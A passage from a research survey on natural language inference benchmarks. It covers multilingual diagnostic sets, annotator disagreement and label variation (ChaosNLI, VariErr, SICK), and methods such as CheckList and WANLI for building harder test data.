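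These standards can conflict. *FANCY* labels the step from "No arrow hit the target" to "Not all arrows hit the target" as a contradiction, presumably because "not all" suggests that some did. RoBERTa predicted "entailment", which is logically correct, but Rocchietti and colleagues counted this as an error. IMPPRES records both labels for such pairs, but a collection that simply merges its sources would penalise a model for applying one standard consistently.

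A collection of existing datasets is limited by what others have built and what its designers noticed. *CURRICULUM* has no dataset devoted to implicature, ellipsis or generic statements, although IMPPRES was available for implicature. Its data on time comes from bAbI, a set of artificial "toy tasks", so it is unlikely to cover contrasts such as the one between writing a report "for two hours" and "in two hours". Chen and Gao planned to replace weak datasets as better ones appeared. That would improve the existing categories, but finding missing ones requires comparing the collection with a separate inventory of kinds of inference.

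### Languages other than English

Most benchmarks in other languages have no diagnostic set. The *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* compares 21 benchmarks and marks only five as having one, though it overlooks at least one more, the English SuperGLUE set whose layout *FANCY* copied. Two of the five are multilingual collections that rely on machine translation. *XTREME*, the paper introducing one of these collections, warns that its translated test sets are too noisy to treat as correct.

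ALUE's Arabic diagnostic set is closely modelled on GLUE's. According to the survey, it adds categories such as relative clauses and topicalisation, which moves a phrase to the front of a sentence, but drops factivity and ellipsis. Comparing scores on the two sets therefore cannot show whether a model handles factive verbs such as "know", or omitted words, as well in Arabic as in English.

Chinese linguists created the diagnostic set for *CLUE*, which exposed weaknesses in the models of 2020. Most of its nine categories also apply to English, but many of the nine phenomena in *SLING* (2022) are unique to Chinese. *SLING* contains 38,000 pairs of similar sentences. The language models tested scored 70%, and native speakers scored 97%. *SLING* isn't an NLI dataset, but some features of Chinese grammar also affect inference. For instance, Mandarin verbs have no tense endings, and a reader may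 need a particle such as *le* to tell that an event is complete.

French has a set on quantifiers, a translation of FraCaS, and DACCORD, which has about 1,000 pairs devoted to contradiction. In *Neurosymbolic AI for Natural Language Inference in French*, Skandalis, Abzianidze and colleagues (2025) adapted an English theorem prover to French and had to add rules for negation. One problem was *personne*, which means "person" in *une personne* but "nobody" in *il n'y a personne*. A list of inference types drawn up for English would include "nobody" under negation, but it would give a designer no reason to test whether a model can distinguish these two uses.

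Translation can also change what an item tests. Avais, de Paiva and Real (2026), in *Textual Inference in Portuguese*, translated seven FraCaS problems with chatbots and corrected the results by hand. In their version, "No really great tenors are modest" becomes *Não há grandes tenores modestos*, or "There are no modest great tenors". The answer is the same, but the item no longer tests "no" with a separate predicate. The seven problems also happen to illustrate a contrast that English lacks, since *grande* usually means "great" before a noun, as in *grandes tenores*, and "large" after it, as in *animais grandes*. An inventory for Portuguese should therefore include adjective position.

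In August 2025, Avais and colleagues asked three chatbots, ChatGPT, Maritalk and Evaristo, each problem ten times. ChatGPT's most frequent answer was correct for six of the seven problems. The premises of the one it got wrong are that every Canadian resident can travel freely within Europe and that every Canadian resident is a resident of North America. These premises don't settle whether every North American resident can travel freely within Europe, but ChatGPT answered "no" all ten times, possibly because it relied on information about actual travel rules. The results for Maritalk and Evaristo are hard to interpret because some of their answers differ between the paper's tables. Seven problems are also too few to rank systems.

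Adapting a test set properly to another language can require writing new problems as well as translating the old ones. According to Avais and colleagues, the Greek version of FraCaS contains translations of the 346 original problems and 428 new ones added to deal with Greek syntax.

### Questions from linguists and literary scholars

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) requires explanations instead of labels. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 questions in English, each with an ideal answer. Human experts scored the answers of 17 models as 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the maximum for selected overlapping categories.

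| Category | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All logic | 77 | 45.3% |
| Possibility and necessity | 18 | 51.6% |
| Conditionals | 11 | 49.5% |
| "And", "or", "not" and "if" (propositional logic) | 39 | 48.1% |
| Syllogisms | 7 | 38.2% |
| All linguistics | 177 | 39.2% |
| Word meaning | 37 | 31.3% |
| All literary and textual analysis | 96 | 36.9% |
| Misleading premises and altered wording | 20 | 25.4% |

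The averages are low partly because they include small models and two that had not been trained to follow instructions. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 72% overall. Logic was the strongest area for the leading commercial models too. When the experts scored each skill in an answer separately, these models received full marks on 73% of the logic judgements, 61% of the linguistics judgements and 53% of the judgements about texts.

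The order of the three broad areas seems fairly reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol's grades for the models' answers to reworded questions gave the same order. The finer differences are less certain. Seven questions are too few to establish that syllogisms are harder than conditionals, for example, and only one human expert scored each answer, and that expert could see which model had written it.

Open answers can reveal gaps in a model's reasoning that a label would hide. One item draws a conclusion about the future from a statement about the past, which breaks the logical pattern the argument appears to follow. Thirteen of the 17 models got half marks, and Foster and colleagues report that models often identified the pattern without explaining the change of tense. In an NLI item, a model could answer "neutral" without taking the tense into account.

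Explanations are much harder to score than NLI labels. Another automatic judge, Qwen3 14B, gave full marks to an answer that invented a vinyl record to explain a joke about a phone number and a shirt. It would therefore make sense to keep labels for the main test and ask for explanations on a sample of items.

Some questions have more than one correct reading. In one, a speaker says there is a lot of backstory to explain, and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." This can mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and the ideal answer gives both meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only the first and DeepSeek R1 only the second. If the hypothesis were "The listener wants to hear the backstory", the nearest NLI label would be neutral, but that label would also fit a reply that had nothing to do with the backstory.

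## What if people disagree about the answer?

One SNLI caption describes a sunrise in which "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of SNLI's five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the official label is entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, later showed the pair to 100 new annotators, of whom 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

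Entropy measures how evenly such answers are spread. If pₖ is the share of annotators who choose label k, then:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For the parachute pair, the entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. Entropy is 0 if everybody agrees and about 1.58 bits if the three labels are equally popular.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Official label | Entailment / neutral / contradiction | Entropy |
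|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | Entailment | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0.37 |
| A person is gliding with a parachute | The person is falling to safety | Entailment | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Sorry but that's how it is | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it | Contradiction | 48 / 12 / 40 | 1.40 |

People disagree about the last pair, which Madaan and colleagues discuss, because "sorry" can be an apology or a way of refusing to give one. Nearly everyone agrees on a label for the headphones pair, but it differs from the official label.

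### A hundred labels per item

In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected 50 judgements on each of nearly 500 NLI items, using a graded scale instead of three labels. According to Nie and colleagues, the pair found that the disagreements were reproducible, which random careless mistakes would not be. Researchers now use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation rather than mistakes.

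Yixin Nie went further with ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels, chosen from the original options, for each of 1,514 SNLI items, 1,599 MultiNLI items and 1,532 abductive items. The SNLI and MultiNLI items come from the development sets, and only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label for each.

Careless labels would look like real disagreement, so Nie and colleagues screened the annotators. They first collected items on which more than 95% of 50 people agreed. Applicants had to label five of these items correctly, and about 40% of those applying for the SNLI and MultiNLI work failed. The researchers then mixed more of these items into the real work and blocked anyone who labeled fewer than 75% of them correctly.

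The new majority differed from the official label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. To check whether the new majorities were stable, Nie and colleagues had a separate group give another 100 labels to each of 200 SNLI items and 200 MultiNLI items. The two groups' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items, while the second group's majority matched the official label on only 78% and 66%, respectively.

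These figures describe unusually contentious items. In a pilot study of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed, the average entropy was less than half that in ChaosNLI. Most SNLI and MultiNLI pairs are probably closer to the pilot items.

### Separating mistakes from different readings

A hundred labels show how far people disagree, but not whether the minority misread the sentence. To find out, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to label 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and explain each label in one sentence. Annotators could choose several labels for an item, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

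A label counts as an error if, in the second round, none of the people who chose it still approves of their own explanation. For example, one premise says that "they" made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local residents. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one of them also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". All four rejected this explanation in the second round, including the annotator who wrote it, who may have been thinking of another item.

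The annotators withdrew support from 221 of their explanations, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels turned out to be errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation in place.

The rule can discard a label that other annotators find reasonable, and it keeps a label based on a misreading if the annotator who chose it defends it. For example, one premise says that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction but later withdrew it, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense. If the other three judge each explanation by majority instead, agreement on the remaining labels (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) is 0.69, compared with 0.50 after self-review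 and 0.35 before any review.

Reviewing every label this way is slow, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could find the errors by reading the explanations and ranking the labels by how doubtful they were. The 100 labels it ranked most doubtful included 46 errors, compared with 47 for a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements and about 15 for a random ranking.

### Labelling errors in SICK

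The annotators of SICK, a dataset of nearly 10,000 pairs of simplified captions, got an example of each label but no strict definitions. They also weren't told that the sentences described pictures. As a result, the pair "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag" was labeled neutral. In 2017 and 2018, Aikaterini-Lida Kalouli and others published work on correcting the labels.

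Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, then tested whether clearer instructions would help. Twelve graduate students relabelled 224 randomly chosen pairs in both directions, with three students for each direction. The instructions told them to treat the first sentence as a picture caption, to assume that matching descriptions referred to the same people and events, and to justify each answer. Their labels differed from the originals in 17% of cases.

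If we assume, as in the new instructions, that both sentences are about the same woman, the original label for the bag pair is plainly wrong. Without that assumption the label is defensible, so the instructions are a large part of the problem.

The students made mistakes too. One labelled a sentence about sumo wrestlers fighting and a sentence about a man riding a water toy as a contradiction because "the subjects and activities are completely different". Under the instructions, the correct label was neutral. Without the written justification, nobody could have told whether the student had misread the sentences or misunderstood the label.

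Kalouli and colleagues also marked features that might make the pairs harder for people. The table shows the average percentage agreement with and without each feature.

| Feature | Pairs with it | Pairs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether the sentences describe the same thing | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Loosely defined words | 59.6 | 77.2 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 90.5 | 71.3 |
| Quantifier in the second sentence | 80.5 | 72.5 (not significant) |

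Negation probably made agreement easier because SICK's negations are simple, as in "Nobody is holding a hedgehog" and "Someone is holding a hedgehog". Loosely defined words caused more disagreement. Three students chose three different labels for "A man is talking on the phone" and "A man is making a phone call".

Agreement also depended on which sentence came first. All 12 students agreed that a dog sprinting in the water is running in the water. When the sentences were swapped, 25% still chose entailment and 75% chose neutral. Someone who treats "sprinting" and "running" as near-synonyms agrees with a stricter reader in the first direction but not in the second.

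Researchers still use SICK. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* reports 83% accuracy on all three labels for a simple, interpretable model. On a version with only the entailment and contradiction pairs, the model scores 96%, two points below the neural model RoBERTa. Such scores are hard to interpret if careful annotators would reject about a sixth of the dataset's labels.

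### Two lists of reasons

In 2022, Nan-Jiang Jiang and Marie-Catherine de Marneffe published a taxonomy of disagreement in NLI. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) describes its ten categories, which fall into three groups. Some of the examples in the table come from that paper, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Source of the disagreement | Category | Example |
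|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentences | Word meaning | Is a hill covered by grass a mountain? |
| | Implicature | An organisation hopes to take on 25 or 35 more people when a new building opens. Is there a waiting list? |
| | Presupposition | "She may not realise that the shop has closed." Has it closed? |
| | Probability | A report shows that a year was productive and successful. Does it show that success requires productivity? |
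| | Imperfect text | A spelling mistake or a missing word makes the sentence unclear |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Coreference | Are the woman with a bag and the woman without one the same person? |
| | Time | Someone on the way to the subway decides to walk. Does "You wake up early and decide to walk" describe this? |
| | Question as hypothesis | A question is neither true nor false |
| Habits of annotators | Small additions | The hypothesis adds a plausible detail that only some annotators accept |
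| | Word overlap | Sunlight turned her auburn hair gold. Did it become golden, "then the sunlight hit it"? |

The last example shows how hard it can be to tell the categories apart. Jayaweera and Dorr think annotators may choose entailment because the sentences share so many words, even though the hypothesis reverses the order of events. But "then" could also be a typo for "when", in which case the problem is imperfect text and entailment is a reasonable answer.

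Jayaweera and Dorr argue that ambiguity in the sentences deserves the most attention because clearer instructions can fix gaps in the guidelines. They want systems to detect an ambiguous pair, classify the ambiguity, write out the possible readings and only then draw inferences. This would help a fact-checker see that a claim is supported on one reading and unsupported on another.

However, their boundary between disagreements that come from the text and those that come from the guidelines is less firm than it looks, because it depends partly on how much the guidelines specify. Guidelines that require strict entailment would make the waiting-list hypothesis neutral, just as guidelines about coreference settle the label for the bag pair.

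*LiTEx* sorts the explanations that annotators write into eight categories, aiming to capture cases where people agree on a label for different reasons. The examples here are explanations an annotator might give.

| Basis | Category | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Coreference | "The man" is the guitarist mentioned earlier |
| | Syntactic | One sentence is the passive of the other |
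| | Semantic | A sofa is a couch |
| | Pragmatic | "Stopped smoking" implies that she used to smoke |
| | Absence of mention | The text does not give the price |
| | Logic conflict | There cannot be exactly two dogs and exactly three |
| World knowledge | Factual | Paris is in France |
| | Inferential | People who wear headphones are usually listening to something |

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied these categories to VariErr and to LiveNLI, a set of 122 MultiNLI items with 1,404 explanations. On a sample from each dataset, two trained annotators reached agreement (kappa) of about 0.8, far higher than TaxiNLI's annotators, who tagged the sentence pairs rather than explanations.

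The results show that annotators have stable habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. In VariErr, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% to nearly 60% across annotators. Hong and colleagues also found pairs of annotators who both noted that the premise did not mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They had read the sentences the same way and disagreed about how to label missing information.

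Annotators can agree on a label for different reasons. When all four VariErr annotators chose the same label, their explanation categories overlapped by an average of 0.76, where 1 is complete overlap. The corresponding figure for LiveNLI was 0.62. A tag for the phenomenon a reader needs to understand to label a pair may therefore apply to only some readers.

### How much does formal structure explain?

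Logical words are an obvious possible cause of disagreement. Readers often check whether the hypothesis describes the same situation in more general terms, and words such as "no" and "few" can make that strategy fail. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether monotonicity, the direction in which a word can be made more general or specific, predicts disagreement in ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items.

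A program looked for words on a fixed list and used the grammar of the sentence to estimate which part each word affected. It then put each hypothesis into one of four classes:

- 2,558 were upward, which included every sentence without a word on the list.
- 402 were downward, because of words such as "not", "few" and "without".
- 125 were non-monotone, because of words such as "most" and "only".
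- 28 were mixed.

People generally disagreed less about upward hypotheses. If we pick one upward hypothesis and one from the other classes at random, the upward one has the lower entropy about 64% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the mix of datasets, since SNLI has mostly upward hypotheses and less disagreement. When we held the dataset constant, the difference in entropy was only about 0.04 bits, compared with about a quarter of a bit between SNLI and MultiNLI.

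Predicting which individual items would divide people was much harder. The four classes explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variance in entropy. A model with 20 features, including counts of negations and quantifiers in both sentences, explained 5.0%. Given one item with disagreement above the median and one below it, the model would identify the more disputed item about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

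Choi also compared the kinds of disagreement in 498 items that have both VariErr judgements and LiTEx categories. Explanations based on a logic conflict appeared for 21% of the upward items and 23% of the others. Among items with more than one original label, 33% of the upward ones and 40% of the others contained an error. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The study's percentages may not hold for ordinary items, because ChaosNLI includes only SNLI and MultiNLI items that had already divided annotators. The program also ignores conditionals, questions, negative prefixes and the effect of one logical word inside another. For example, it classed "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful" as upward. With the premise that such offices "can be very helpful", this hypothesis received 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction, one of the most even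 splits that Choi reports.

Choi alone checked the program's output on 300 hypotheses. The program was almost always right when it labeled a hypothesis upward, but about one in nine of the hypotheses it put in other classes contained no relevant logical word. Choi calculated that the group difference could become negligible if these errors fell on the worst possible items, and so weakened the conclusion about that difference.

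The study's method is another reason not to dismiss monotonicity. The program recorded whether a logical word was present, not whether the label depended on it, and readers can ignore about half of the negations in MultiNLI. The study therefore shows that these words predict disagreement poorly, but not that people agree on difficult monotonicity inferences. Testing that would require pairs that differ only in monotonicity, as Choi suggests.

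*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalysed VariErr and found that other visible features, such as sentence length and shared words, barely helped predict which labels would depart from the consensus. The odds of a departure were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this result is partly circular because the analysis used the annotations to identify those items. It is more informative that annotators were less likely to retract their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that many of those labels were deliberate interpretations rather than mistakes.

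### Are the models' remaining errors really errors?

When people disagree about the answer to an item, a model marked wrong may have chosen a different reading. Madaan and colleagues examined this with six base models, which had not received the additional training that turns a model into an assistant. None scored above 70% on the third and hardest round of Adversarial NLI, while the best models reached 80% to 90% on some other benchmarks.

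The table shows their accuracy on the contentious items in ChaosNLI, first measured against the official label and then against the majority of the 100 new labels.

| Model | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 → 55.5 | 49.5 → 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4 → 58.5 | 57.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6 → 67.3 | 64.0 → 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 → 48.2 | 50.0 → 53.2 |
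| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1 → 64.3 | 54.0 → 51.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9 → 67.8 | 60.2 → 67.0 |

Replacing the official labels raised the MultiNLI scores of five of the six models, two of them by more than six points. The official labels had understated the models' ability on these items.

Madaan and colleagues then read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". The model answered neutral. The official label is contradiction, but 31 of 100 people also chose neutral.

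This is good evidence that most of the remaining errors were disputable, although a sample of 40 items cannot rule out some clear mistakes. If 7% of the model's errors were clear mistakes, a random sample of 40 would contain none about 5% of the time. The researchers also knew which items the model had failed, and people who look for ambiguity can often find it. A fairer comparison would include items that the model got right, and the people judging the items would not know which were which.

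These scores date from late 2024. Phi-3 medium, which got 87.4% of SNLI pairs right in the more recent tests by Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, is also a 2024 model. We can't tell from either result how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do on SNLI, MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI.

The ChaosNLI labels suggest where scores on SNLI and MultiNLI should stop rising. Examples whose majority label changed make up 3.8% of SNLI's development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's. A model that always gave the new majority answer would therefore score about 96% and 95%, even if every other official label were correct. To score higher, it would have to reproduce labels that most people reject. ChaosNLI does not include Adversarial NLI, so there is no similar estimate for that dataset.

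### Ambiguity in an inventory

An inventory could treat ambiguity as a category like negation, as a property that every item has to some degree, or as a reason to exclude an item. The organisers of the first RTE challenges excluded ambiguous items. This makes scores easier to interpret but changes what the dataset covers. In Kalouli and colleagues' data, removing the pairs people disagreed on would disproportionately remove those with loosely defined words or unclear reference, and readers have to deal with both in ordinary text.

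A single "ambiguous" category would not help much with diagnosis, because a model might handle one kind of disagreement well and another badly. The category would include both the parachute pair, where people disagree about what is likely, and "Sorry but that's how it is", where they disagree about what a word means.

It seems better to record the distribution of labels for every item and use the existing tags, such as word meaning, coreference or implicature, to mark the cause of any disagreement. How to handle an item then depends on why people disagree about it.

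| Why annotators disagree | Example | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions leave something open | One woman with a bag, or two? | State the assumption and collect new labels |
| The wording has two readings | "Sorry but that's how it is" | Keep the item, tag the source and list the readings |
| People differ on what is likely | Is the parachutist falling to safety? | Keep the percentages, or ask for a graded answer |
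| Some readers make a logical mistake | "Some roses fade quickly" | Take the label from logic and keep the votes separately |
| An annotator slips | The Jesuit entailment | Remove that label but keep the item |
| The text is garbled | A missing word | Repair the item or exclude it |

The main drawback is the cost of collecting enough labels, because five votes per item are too few to describe a split. If 60% of people would choose entailment and 40% neutral, five random annotators will produce a majority for neutral about 32% of the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) trained models on different numbers of ChaosNLI labels per item. About 10 labels gave most of the improvement in matching the human percentages, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people most.

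Those numbers apply to training one kind of model on already contentious items, so they are only a rough guide for a test set. A designer could start with five labels per item and collect more only where at least one annotator disagrees. In SNLI and MultiNLI, all five annotators agreed on about 58% of the checked pairs, so those pairs would need no more labels, though a larger group might have disagreed on a few of them.

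## How can error analysis guide the next dataset?

A designer with a limited budget has to decide which items to write as well as how to label them. One approach is to find what current systems get wrong and collect more items of that kind. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2010, and some have tested whether the resulting data is better.

### Marking the steps in shared data

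Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010), in *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You*, called on the whole field to annotate one shared collection of RTE pairs. A team interested in kinship, for example, would mark every pair that depends on it and the point in the inference where it matters. Teams could add phenomena to the list, and they would redefine any category that annotators could not agree on.

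Some researchers thought overall scores gave developers too little guidance. Most pairs require a system to handle several phenomena, so a team that solved coreference perfectly might see almost no improvement in its score.

In a pilot study, two annotators tagged 210 pairs from the fifth RTE challenge with the phenomena needed to determine each pair's label. In one illustration, the premise mentions "the purchase of LexCorp by BMI for $2Bn". To infer "BMI acquired another company", a reader must know that LexCorp is a company, treat the noun "purchase" as an action, identify BMI as the buyer and connect purchasing with acquiring. For the hypothesis "BMI bought LexCorp for $3.4Bn", there are also tags for the different amount and for the rule that one sale has one price.

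| Phenomenon | Share of pairs | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 35.0% | 0.70 |
| Simple rewriting, such as "purchase" to "acquire" | 32.6% | 0.58 |
| Relation between words | 25.0% | 0.74 |
| Relation that the text leaves implicit | 23.3% | 0.63 |
| Noun that describes an action | 8.3% | 0.51 |
| Reasoning with numbers | 4.0% | 0.85 |

Sammons and colleagues then compared the tags with the answers of the five best systems in the challenge. One system failed on all ten pairs that required reasoning with numbers. Another failed on 81% of the pairs in which the premise mentions the people and things in the hypothesis but does not connect them in the same way. Developers can use results like these to decide what to work on.

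A classifier given only the tags correctly predicted the label of 97% of the pairs, partly because some tags apply only to pairs that are not entailments and so reveal the label. Without those tags, its accuracy was 75%.

### A grid of capabilities and tests

Software engineers often test a program one function at a time without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that applies this idea to language models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as negation and coreference, and whose columns are three types of test. The examples here adapt these types to NLI, starting from the premise "Smith signed the contract on Tuesday" and the hypothesis "Smith signed the contract".

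| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple items with known labels | Change the premise to "Smith did not sign the contract" | Contradiction |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | Replace "Smith" with "Patel" in both sentences | Still entailment |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should matter in a known way | Replace "Smith" with "Patel" in the hypothesis only | No longer entailment |

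Invariance tests work even on unlabelled text, because the tester only checks whether the model's answer changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three other tasks, including sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive or negative. Three commercial systems failed more than 90% of items such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

They also gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Six got no guidance, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and software for filling in templates.

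| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The groups were small, and participants judged for themselves how serious each fault was. Still, the list alone accounted for most of the improvement. People without it mainly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and missed faults in other areas.

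A list of capabilities also helps people notice which ones are missing. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial systems found many faults they had not known about and proposed new capabilities to test, such as recognising a complaint that depends on what customers expect.

*LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) uses CheckList to test NLI models on 17 capabilities, with 363 templates that produce 363,000 examples. Its list of capabilities is based on TaxiNLI's categories rather than on the errors of particular systems. It adds numerical reasoning and pragmatic inferences such as implicature, which TaxiNLI's designers had left out as too rare. Numerical reasoning and implicature turned out to be among the hardest capabilities for the models of the time. An analysis of errors on MultiNLI would probably have missed this, because MultiNLI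 has few examples of either.

### Linguists who change the instructions

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts can fix gaps in a dataset while crowdworkers are still writing it. Three groups of about 30 workers wrote hypotheses for sentences from *Slate* magazine in five weekly rounds. The control group had much the same instructions as MultiNLI's workers.

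For the other two groups, five linguists examined the data after every round. They trained a model on it, tested the model on GLUE's diagnostic set and HANS, looked for words that predicted the label, and read examples. They then banned the most predictive words for each label. They also offered a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for meeting a challenge, such as reasoning about time, using a relative clause or relying on background knowledge. One of these groups could discuss the task with the linguists in an online chat.

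| | Control | Linguists | Linguists and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Cost per example, including experts' time | $0.38 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

With the linguists involved, the data became harder for models, and fewer labels could be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Some of the extra difficulty may come from less clear labels, since annotators also agreed less often. Training on the new data did not improve results on Adversarial NLI or on MultiNLI's other genres, and the chat had no measurable benefit.

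Workers attempted the challenges in only 29% of examples without the chat and 21% with it, and they tended to avoid the more abstract ones. A designer who needs 400 items about time should therefore set a quota instead of relying on an optional bonus.

### Changing the writing task

*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of asking for hypotheses. Professional annotators wrote 8,500 examples with each method, using premises from Wikipedia. The researchers measured how often a model could guess the label from the hypothesis alone. They also trained RoBERTa on each set, then trained it further on eight other language tasks and averaged its scores on those tasks.

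| What the annotators worked from | Label guessed from the hypothesis | Average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A premise and three empty boxes | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| A whole paragraph as the premise | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Boxes that already contained the premise, for editing | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Boxes that already contained a similar sentence, for editing | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Two similar premises, with a hypothesis true or false of only the first | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 |

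RoBERTa did better on other tasks when first trained with the simple method than with any of the new ones, although all five methods improved on the 67.3 it scored without NLI training. XLNet also did best with the simple method, but by smaller margins.

These negative results concern training data. For a test set, it matters more that editing the premise lowered the accuracy of guessing labels from the hypothesis alone to 40.4%, not far above the 33% expected by chance. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the new methods may suit evaluation. But they did not count the kinds of inference in each set, so we don't know whether any of the methods broadens coverage.

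### Asking a model for more hard items

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had a language model write new items similar to those that another model found difficult:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training.
2. For each of these, they found four other pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented in a similar way. Such pairs often require similar reasoning.
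3. They showed each group of five to GPT-3, which wrote five new pairs. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair and could revise or reject it.

To measure the variation in step 3, they saved a copy of RoBERTa after each pass through the training data. If pₑ(y) is the probability that the copy from pass e gives to label y, the score is:

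σ = the largest value, over the three labels y, of the standard deviation of pₑ(y) across passes

If the probability of entailment goes from 0.2 to 0.8, then 0.3, then 0.9, its standard deviation is about 0.30. If it stays at 0.9, the standard deviation is zero.

One group included a pair in which a 5% chance of no defects is restated as a 95% chance of a defect. From this group, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

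The result, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs. Training RoBERTa on WANLI instead of MultiNLI, which is about four times larger, raised its accuracy from 68% to 73% on GLUE's diagnostic set, from 78% to 89% on HANS and from 32% to 41% on Adversarial NLI. This is the best training result of the experiments described here, but Liu and colleagues could not afford to test which steps produced it.

WANLI adds less coverage, because every new pair started from a pattern in MultiNLI. It also leaves out MultiNLI's telephone conversations, which contain many pairs that combine "and" or "or" with a quantifier. GPT-3 copied abstract patterns and contradictions poorly, and only 15% of the final pairs were contradictions. Liu and colleagues mention that the examples in step 1 could be chosen by experts or by category label. A designer could then give the model five tagged examples of, say, sub-clausal negation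 and ask for more.

Language models also introduce word patterns of their own. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) identified the words that give away the label when GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses from SNLI's instructions. Using only ten words, a simple classifier labeled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly. Two of the words that marked Llama's neutral hypotheses, "someone" and "catch", came from an example in the instructions. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 used some of the crowdworkers' shortcuts more consistently than they did.

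Some of the labels were wrong too. In a sample, Proebsting and Poliak accepted at least 90% of each model's contradictions, but only 84% of GPT-4's entailments and 70% of Mistral's.

WANLI seems to have less of this problem. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 41.6% right on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. This may be because GPT-3 saw different examples each time and people assigned the labels. Newer models may write more varied items, but a designer should still check the whole set for words that give away the label.

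### What errors cannot reveal

Error analysis cannot reveal problems with ellipsis if the dataset contains no examples of it. Schlegel and colleagues likewise argue that if the training data never required a skill, test data from the same source cannot reveal whether a model lacks it.

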